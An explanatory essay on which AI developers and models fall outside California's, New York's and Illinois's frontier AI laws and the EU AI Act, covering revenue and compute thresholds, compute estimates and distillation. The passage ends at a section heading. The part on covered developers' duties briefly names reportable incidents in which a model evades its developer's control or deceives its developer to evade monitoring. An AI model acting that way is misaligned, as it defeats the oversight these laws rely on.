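# Which AI developers do frontier AI laws leave out?

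## What do frontier AI laws require, and whom are they meant to bind?

Frontier AI laws impose safety and disclosure duties on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The four that matter most at the end of 2026 are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and the part of the European Union's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. Such laws seem to spare critics of AI companies from choosing which developer to criticise, because if one law binds every developer, all of them must meet the same minimum requirements.

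No well-known author seems to have defended that conclusion at length, but a US law firm has argued for the main premise. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers of advanced models will deploy them in those states as well as everywhere else.

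The best case for the conclusion is that, without a law, criticism of one laboratory puts pressure on that laboratory alone. If it responds by testing for longer or releasing less, a competitor that nobody is watching can take its customers. Critics also tend to target the laboratories that publish most, because a detailed safety report gives them more to quote. A common rule would fix both problems by imposing the same expense on all competitors and requiring the quiet ones to publish. Critics could then argue about whether the rule is strict enough and whether anyone enforces it.

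California's legislature reasoned similarly. In the findings that open SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently, so reporting had to be mandatory and standardised. Anthropic supported SB 53, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and the Daily Herald reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill.

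But the same findings show that California chose not to cover every developer. The legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", though they conceded that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, quotes his warning at the time that a focus on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". The law he later signed uses the same computing-power threshold as the bill he vetoed.

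### Models, training and weights

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, rather than on hand-written rules. The weights scale the signals passing through a neural network, and so determine how the network turns an input, such as a question, into an output.

Training sets a model's weights. The developer runs the model on a huge amount of text, code or images, measures how far its outputs are from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Further rounds then make the model useful, either with narrower material (fine-tuning) or with rewards for good answers (reinforcement learning).

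Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Legislators use it as a stand-in for capability because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and because a developer can estimate the figure before a run begins. The state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU sets the threshold for its stricter duties at 10^25, a tenth of that.

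Once training ends, a model's weights are files. A developer can keep them on its own servers and sell access, which lets it monitor how customers use the model and cut them off. If it publishes the files instead, anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### What a covered developer has to do

The three state laws share most of their wording, and all address catastrophic risk. They define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the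 control of its developer or user.

Anyone who has trained a model above the 10^26 threshold, or has started to, is a frontier developer and has a few duties. It must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report covers basics such as a contact route, the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. A frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

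A frontier developer counts as large, and must do much more, if it and its affiliates together had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from using its own models internally. Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send summaries of any assessments of internal use to the state, normally every three months.

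State requirements became more uniform partly because New York weakened its own, which were originally further from California's. The RAISE bill that awaited the governor's signature in 2025 banned the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no such ban, and its fines are a tenth as large. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is stricter on one point, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report with redactions.

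Under the EU rules, a developer's duties depend on its model, not its revenue. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems and restated that the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models.

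| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Dates of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (a model above 10^26 FLOP), with heavier duties for large ones (revenue above $500 million) | All: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection. Large: framework, risk-assessment summaries | $1 million per violation, large developers only | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | 1 January 2026 |
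| New York RAISE Act | The same two tiers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | All: transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours. Large: framework, risk-assessment summaries, disclosure statement filed with the state | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
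| Illinois SB 315 | The same two tiers | All: transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours, whistleblower protection. Large: framework, risk-assessment summaries, disclosure statement, annual independent audit | As in New York | Attorney General; state emergency management agency | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers placing a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, with heavier duties for systemic-risk models (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) | All: documentation, copyright policy, training-content summary. Systemic risk: evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 |

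In the 2024 version of the AI Act, Article 101 sets the EU fine and Article 111 sets the last date, giving providers two extra years for any model on the EU market before 2 August 2025. In December 2026, a provider can therefore be required to comply fully for its newest model while it is still bringing an older one into compliance. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect only four months ago, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported.

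The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models spells out concrete measures for meeting the AI Act's broadly worded duties. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but following it creates no legal presumption that they comply.

The public will see only part of the information these laws produce. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. Instead, the public gets an annual digest of anonymised, aggregated incident data, which California must produce from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. These digests could show that the number of incidents is rising without showing whose models caused them.

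The minimum that frontier AI laws set for all large developers is mostly a duty to disclose. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" dangerous capabilities and their mitigation, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Neither statute sets the danger threshold or prescribes a test. A developer breaks the law if it violates its own framework, so one that promises little can comply as fully as one that promises a lot, probably at less legal risk. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes the bargain behind California's SB 53 as one in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Critics would still have reason to compare developers' frameworks even if the laws covered every developer.

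Frontier AI laws cover only some AI developers. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals and found broad agreement on how to govern frontier models, but disagreement on which models and developers to govern.

### Three ways of being left out

Some developers fall outside the laws' definitions, so anything they publish about safety is voluntary. A company has no duties under the three state laws if its largest model took fewer than 10^26 operations, however rich the company is, or if it only builds products on somebody else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the RAISE Act does not cover firms that merely use, host or license other developers' models, including through an API, a connection to the developer's own servers. New York also exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research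 on AI. New York and Illinois both define a "person" by a list that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", so their laws appear to exclude government laboratories too.

Other developers fall within the definitions but have lighter duties. A frontier developer below the revenue line must publish the basic transparency report and report incidents, but it doesn't need a framework or a summary of its risk assessments. The civil-penalty clauses in all three state laws apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that ignores its reporting duties breaks the law without risking those fines. California does let employees of a smaller frontier developer sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. In Europe, the lighter duties apply to providers of models without systemic risk. Critics of companies with lighter duties can check some disclosures, but probably not the risk assessments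 they most want to read.

The last group is developers that the laws cover but regulators can't practically reach. The EU rules apply to providers "irrespective of whether" they are established in the Union, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and California's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention location. But to collect a fine, a regulator needs the developer to have some tie to the jurisdiction, such as an office, a bank account, staff, paying customers or a local representative. A developer with none of these may not deliver any of the documents the law requires.

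These gaps call for different remedies. Legislators can redraw a definition or extend a duty if they have the votes, but passing a law won't give them leverage over a company that keeps nothing in their territory.

A developer's duties can also differ between jurisdictions. Suppose a laboratory earns $200 million a year, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it in both California and Europe. In California it is a frontier developer with the light duties. In Europe the model is at 20 times the systemic-risk threshold, so the laboratory has the full set of duties. A company with $3 billion in revenue whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations falls under none of the three state laws, but the EU presumes that its model poses a systemic risk as soon as the company offers it there.

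## Which developers are left out by the revenue threshold?

The revenue threshold leaves out frontier developers that spend heavily on training but have little revenue. They have only the light duties, which the three state laws don't enforce with fines. The clearest candidate at the end of 2026 is Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco company that has raised billions of dollars from investors, but it isn't clear that it has trained a model big enough for the state laws to apply at all.

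### How the test works

All three state laws set the threshold at $500 million in gross revenue, which is what a company takes in from its business before subtracting costs. Investors' money isn't revenue, so a laboratory can raise $5 billion, spend all of it on chips and still have gross revenue of zero. The laws count all of a company's sales, not only its AI sales or its sales in the state.

They also use the year's actual total. Startups often give the press an annualised "run rate" instead, usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. Suppose a laboratory's monthly sales climb steadily from about $4 million in January to $50 million in December. It can advertise a run rate of $600 million, but it earned only about $325 million that year, so it doesn't count as large.

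Affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold too. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. A rich company therefore can't avoid the threshold by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. Google DeepMind would meet the threshold through the revenue of its parent, Alphabet, even if it sold nothing itself. The revenue of an investor without control doesn't count. But none of the three laws defines control, so a big minority stake with special voting rights could lead to a dispute over whether the investor's revenue counts.

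The same rule puts Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent far above the revenue threshold. Alibaba reported revenue of roughly $137 billion for the financial year that ended in March 2025, and Tencent roughly $92 billion for 2024. ByteDance is private, but press estimates put its revenue in the same range. If the state laws don't cover one of these companies, the reason will be that its models used too little training compute or that the states have limited reach into China. It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek, a smaller Chinese laboratory, is above the threshold, because it publishes no accounts and the revenue of High-Flyer, a hedge fund with the same owner, would count too.

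Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing laboratory becomes large late. Take one that earns $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027:

- Throughout 2027 its status depends on the $300 million, so it isn't large. With steady sales it passes $500 million for the year in July, but that changes nothing yet. It could train and release the world's most capable model that autumn with only the light duties.
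- On 1 January 2028 it becomes large. California gives it no grace period for publishing a framework, which must cover all its frontier models, including the autumn release.
- It may never have to publish a risk-assessment summary for the autumn model. That duty arises only when a large developer deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one.
- In Illinois its duty to hire an auditor starts 90 days after it first qualifies as large, on 31 March 2028.

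Outsiders can't easily check which developers fall below the revenue threshold, because private companies rarely publish their revenue. From 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement in New York and Illinois, and both states must publish a list of those that have filed. California has no such list. The New York and Illinois lists will help a little, but a developer could be missing from them because it has low revenue, has no frontier model or failed to file.

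### What smaller developers must do, and what happens if they don't

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted California text, divides the duties like this:

| Subject | Frontier developer at or below $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report when releasing a model | Basic facts about the model | Basic facts, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and any outside evaluators' part in them |
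| Frontier AI framework | None | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
| Risks from internal use | No summaries | Send summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Public statements | No materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Same, and none about compliance with its framework |
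| Whistleblowers | No gagging or retaliation; tell covered staff their rights | Same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

California's attorney general can't use SB 53 to fine a developer with $400 million in revenue, even if it conceals a critical safety incident or lies about catastrophic risk. The Act doesn't remove duties under other laws, so the attorney general could perhaps try to sue under a general consumer-protection statute.

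The lack of a fine matters more for incident reporting than for the basic release report. The release report costs almost nothing to produce, and any laboratory that wants customers will publish most of it anyway. But a developer has an obvious reason to keep quiet about an incident, and may be the only one that knows about it.

The whistleblower section is the only part of California's SB 53 that could cost a smaller developer money. An employee who sues for retaliation can ask the court for an order against the developer while the case is pending, and can recover legal fees after winning. Once the employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. But the section excludes contractors and covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk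 of critical safety incidents. A laboratory with a small safety team may have few such employees.

Smaller developers face even less legal risk in New York. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the amended RAISE Act, has no whistleblower section and creates no private right to sue. However, the New York office that runs the scheme can write regulations and may consider adding reporting requirements. Illinois forbids every frontier developer to retaliate against whistleblowers, but the Illinois General Assembly's text creates no right to sue either, so employees would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

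The EU's duties apply regardless of revenue, so a laboratory with no sales can have the same duties as Google. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, based on criteria that include the model's size, training cost, capabilities and number of users, but apparently not its developer's revenue. Even a company with no turnover risks a fine of up to €15 million.

### How California's line rose from $100 million to $500 million

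SB 53 had no revenue test until July 2025. The draft before the State Assembly covered any developer that had trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that month, proposed adding a $100 million revenue threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Anthropic had used the same figure in a transparency proposal published nine days earlier.

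Committee staff also presented the revenue test as an answer to a criticism from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, the expert panel that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The panel had found that training compute alone is an imperfect guide to whom a state should regulate. But it suggested using compute as an easy first filter to find developers that may need closer scrutiny. A revenue test doesn't provide that scrutiny, and can only exclude developers that the compute filter has identified.

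Amendments of 5 September raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. In its analysis for a hearing six days later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the increase among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Other changes removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee didn't explain in the analysis why the new threshold was $500 million rather than, say, $200 million.

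The September amendments also created the lower tier, so they didn't help every small developer. Under the July proposal, a developer had duties only if it met both the compute and revenue thresholds, so a laboratory earning $50 million would have had none. The final law gives that laboratory the light duties. The amendments did help laboratories earning between $100 million and $500 million, by exempting them from the heavy duties.

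In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic defended the exemption by arguing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and shouldn't bear unnecessary burdens. That argument is reasonable for startups in general, but much less persuasive for a company that has already passed the compute test, since a training run of that size probably costs at least tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic also said the bill would create a level playing field, so that developers would not feel pressure to cut back their safety disclosures to compete. That benefit would be lost if a laboratory below the revenue threshold competed at the frontier.

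The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, CCIA and TechNet, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and wanted it to focus on the risk from a model instead of the size of its developer. They cited DeepSeek as evidence that small organisations can build models as capable as those of large ones. They also quoted the governor's panel, which had warned that thresholds based on a developer's properties "may inadvertently ignore key players" and might cover big companies in other industries that are only exploring AI.

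The trade associations' main point holds. Two developers can train equally dangerous models with equal compute, yet only the one with revenue above the threshold has to publish its risk assessments. But some of their argument doesn't apply to SB 53. A company that is only exploring AI won't have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek is also a poor example, because its published figures put its models of the time well below that compute threshold, so removing the revenue test would not have covered it. The associations also represent some of the largest technology companies, which would benefit if smaller rivals had the same paperwork.

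New York later adopted California's $500 million revenue test. Its original RAISE Act defined large developers by compute, and a 2026 amendment replaced that definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* records that the state senate passed the amendment 58 to 1 and that it became law on 27 March 2026. Illinois followed in July.

California may be the first to reconsider its revenue threshold. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The final law instead requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to lawmakers every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether the definition of a large frontier developer captures "well-resourced" ones, and whether outsiders can verify who qualifies. Revenue is a bad measure of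 resources for a laboratory funded by investment, so the department has good reason to propose another measure, such as research spending.

### Well-funded laboratories with few sales

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Its first funding round raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes ‘significant’ investment in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (2026). In March 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia invested a further, undisclosed sum, and Thinking Machines agreed to buy billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware.

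In September, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that Thinking Machines Lab was discussing a raise at a valuation of at least $40 billion. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, put the amount under discussion at $5 billion to $6 billion. The company opened a $5 billion round on 5 November, according to DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, a machine-written Chinese news brief. If it raises the full amount, it will have taken in more than $7 billion from investors. That is at least fourteen times the revenue threshold, but investment does not count as revenue.

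Nvidia's revenue probably won't count either. Investing half of a $5 billion round at that valuation would get Nvidia less than 6% of the company. Even with its earlier investments, Nvidia is unlikely to control the company, so it wouldn't be an affiliate.

Thinking Machines is almost certainly below the revenue threshold for 2026, because its status this year depends on its 2025 revenue. A timeline by FutureSearch, a research firm, shows that the company launched Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models, only in October 2025 and opened it to everyone in December, so it had at most three months of sales that year. Its 2026 revenue will determine its status for 2027.

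It is much less clear whether the company is a frontier developer. In July 2026 it released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters in use, multiplied by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. If Inkling used all its parameters for every token, it would have passed the threshold of 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens, a plausible amount of data. But models this large usually use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time, and would then need many times more data to reach the threshold. Inkling is therefore more likely below the threshold than above it.

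The company's next model, Inkling 2 Small, is even less likely to qualify. DoNews gives it 594 billion parameters, with 17 billion in use at a time, so by the same rule it would need nearly 1,000 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. But FutureSearch lists a gigawatt-scale commitment to Nvidia chips, which should be ample for a training run above 10^26 operations. Thinking Machines would become a frontier developer as soon as it started such a run.

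Two other laboratories fit the same financial pattern, though the figures for them are more than a year old. OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company said at the outset that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and by April 2025 it had reportedly raised about $3 billion. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI, which raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight models. Each company could probably have afforded a training run above 10^26 operations with that money, but neither had announced one when it raised the funds.

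At the end of 2026, the revenue threshold may exempt several laboratories from the heavier duties, or it may exempt none. The state laws won't soon make clear which is true, because the basic transparency report doesn't have to give a model's training compute.

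## Which models are left out by the compute thresholds?

The compute thresholds leave out models that became highly capable with comparatively little training compute. The most important example at the end of 2026 is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. It scored close to the best US models of the time, but its main training run probably used between a tenth and a third of the 10^26 operations that would bring its developer under the state laws. Kimi K3 is probably above the EU's lower threshold. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is so close to the EU threshold that its status depends on how DeepSeek counts the training compute.

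### Estimating a model's training compute

The standard estimate is the rule of thumb that put Thinking Machines' Inkling below the state threshold:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is about how many operations a computer performs on each token for every parameter in use. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

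The formula for training compute should include only active parameters, meaning those the model uses to process a given token. This matters because most large models now have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many small networks, called experts. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, each expert layer in K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 of them per token, plus two that every token passes through. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total but uses only 104 billion for each token. Putting the total into the formula would overestimate its training compute 27-fold.

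DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is an easy case because its developer published both numbers. It had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the state one. A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, would use 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is over the EU threshold but less than a quarter of the state one.

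A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the EU threshold in 23 days and the state threshold in about 230.

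The parameter formula is best treated as a minimum estimate of training compute, because it covers the main run, called pre-training, but not the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. Those later stages now use more compute than they used to.

### Where the strongest Chinese models fall

DeepSeek V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Lockwood's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts its training data at 33 trillion tokens, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* puts it at "more than 32T". The formula gives 9.4 to 9.7 × 10^24 floating-point operations, just under the EU threshold.

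Post-training probably took V4-Pro over the 10^25 threshold. If the figure of 33 trillion tokens is right, an extra 3% of compute would be enough. *DeepSeek V4*, an online comparison of DeepSeek's models by 1011-a, puts post-training for the earlier V3.2 at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training, and describes V4's as unspecified but of comparable scale. Adding 10% brings V4-Pro to about 1.07 × 10^25.

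K3 is harder to estimate because its number of training tokens isn't known. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens for K3's predecessor. That is a reasonable low figure for K3, and would put it at 9.7 × 10^24. With V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens it would be at 2.1 × 10^25, and with 50 trillion at 3.1 × 10^25. To reach the state threshold in pre-training alone, K3 would have needed 160 trillion tokens, almost five times as many as V4-Pro. Even if later training doubled the 50-trillion-token estimate, K3 would remain well below 10^26.

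Estimates of the training compute for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, have to start from the company's earlier models. Z.ai reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens for GLM-5, the first model in the series, released in February 2026. Those figures imply 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. An older and weaker Z.ai model, GLM-4-Plus, may have used more: Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, with low confidence. GLM-5.2 could therefore be on either side of the EU threshold, but is probably under the state one.

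Alibaba's newest Qwen models are the most uncertain case. Its largest open-weight model of early 2025 had 22 billion active parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 4.8 × 10^24 operations. With the same amount of training data, a newer Qwen model would need 46 billion active parameters to reach the EU threshold. To reach the state threshold, it would need about 460 billion, more than four times as many as K3 has. A model that large seems unlikely, but outsiders may find it harder to rule out in future because Alibaba has been leaning towards closed releases.

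| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | EU threshold (10^25) | State threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Under | Under |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Under | Under |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 32–33 trillion | 0.9–1.1 × 10^25 | Borderline, probably over | Under |
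| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | 15.5–50 trillion (assumed) | 1.0–3.1 × 10^25 | Probably over | Under |
| GLM-5.2 (2026) | About 40 billion, if unchanged from GLM-5 | At least 28.5 trillion, on the same assumption | 0.7–3.6 × 10^25 | Unclear | Probably under |
| Newest Qwen models (2026) | Unknown | About 36 trillion (assumed) | Perhaps 0.5 × 10^25 or more | Unclear | Probably under |

### How they compare with US models

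K3 falls below the state threshold but scores close to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, K3 scored 57.1 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from nine evaluations. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 59.9, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.9 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 55.7. The next open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.1. On a separate test of agentic knowledge work, K3 came second only to Fable 5, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

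Those US models are very probably above the state threshold, but this is unconfirmed because the leading US laboratories rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, and that Claude Opus 4, released that May, took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The companies' budgets have grown several-fold since.

Chinese models do less well on other comparisons. Epoch AI found that they had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In October 2026, a comparison of cyber capabilities in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models. The cyber result matters more for these laws than a general index because a serious cyberattack is one of the catastrophes that the state laws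 describe.

A half-year lag makes the gap in coverage less alarming but doesn't close it. By the time a model below the threshold can do something dangerous, a covered developer has probably had to assess a model of its own with a similar ability. Critics can read the published summary of that assessment to get an idea of what the ability involves, but they can't learn from it whether Moonshot or Z.ai tested for the same ability or what safeguards either company added.

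### What each law counts

To decide whether a model is a frontier model, California counts the compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier model. New York and Illinois largely copied this wording.

The short state definitions don't mention synthetic data, which is training material generated by another model or an earlier version of the same one. They also don't prescribe a method for estimating compute or allow a margin of error. A developer with a model at 9.8 × 10^25 operations would have to decide for itself, probably with a lawyer, whether the computation used to generate its synthetic data counts toward the total.

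The EU rules are much more detailed. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to include all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities:

| Kind of computation | EU treatment |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning updates | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible | Counts, including any data the provider discards |
| Earlier training of weights that the provider merges or builds into the model | Counts |
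| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Needn't count |
| Training a "parent" model whose abilities the provider distils into the new one | Needn't count |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | Needn't count |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Needn't count |
| Research experiments that only teach the staff something | Needn't count |

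A provider that has a model write 100 practice solutions and trains on the best ten must count the computation used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to pick the ten. Computation used for evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) does not count, so testing a model more thoroughly does not bring it closer to the threshold.

Because the thresholds leave out research experiments, they measure much less of a laboratory's work. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* examined OpenAI and two Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that most of their R&D compute spending went to work other than final training runs. A company could use far more than 10^26 operations on research in a year without training any single model above the threshold.

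The EU asks only for a provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. For V4-Pro, a 30% margin around 1.07 × 10^25 runs from about 7.5 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25. DeepSeek could honestly estimate a figure on either side of the threshold, though it would have to document its assumptions.

Somebody else may also train a model further after its developer has published the weights, and the laws treat that case separately.

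### Why less compute can produce as capable a model

A model's capabilities depend on its algorithms and data as well as its training compute. Chinese laboratories have had a strong incentive to improve their algorithms and data because US export controls limit their access to advanced chips. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so had to focus on research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026). The best-known result is DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1, which R1 roughly matched on some tests.

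Such improvements soon spread to other companies, because staff change jobs, researchers publish, and rivals work out how new products were built. The compute needed for any given ability therefore keeps falling for everyone. Each year, a fixed threshold will miss more models with that ability, even though it will cover more models overall as companies spend more.

Training on another model's outputs, usually called distillation, also saves compute. The new model learns from a stronger model's answers, so its developer doesn't have to discover everything again. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Distillation also happens openly in the United States. According to Fortune, Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for Inkling.

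It is uncertain how much compute distillation saves. Epoch AI reviewed patchy evidence and guessed that it might improve compute efficiency several-fold across a broad range of tasks. The gain can be much larger on narrow tasks. Small models also learn less from distillation. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. After training on R1's outputs, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 62.1% and a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 33.8%.

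A third reason is computation at the time of use. A reasoning model can work through a problem at length before it answers, try several approaches, or act as an agent that runs software and checks its own results. A customer who pays for more of this computation often gets better answers from the same weights. Moonshot AI launched K3 with its highest thinking effort as the default, according to its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). None of the thresholds counts this computation, except where the EU counts the outputs as training data. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that training thresholds are still useful for initial screening but can't govern what happens to a model after training.

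In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' compute probably couldn't fully close the gap through efficiency. K3 came out three months later and nearly closed it, at least on public benchmarks. Perhaps the US models it competed with took less than ten times K3's compute. K3's later training may also have been much larger than the formula suggests, since codepointer reports that its reinforcement learning involved 51 million sandboxes (isolated practice computers). Or the benchmarks may overstate K3's abilities, which would fit with the larger gap in cyber capabilities. With so few published figures, it's hard to tell these explanations apart.

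Compute can overstate capability too. Epoch thinks Grok-3 was probably inefficient for its size. Epoch's list of models at or above the EU threshold also includes Inflection-2, a 2023 chatbot model, and Saudi Aramco's Metabrain, neither of which would count as advanced today.

### Moving a model across the EU threshold

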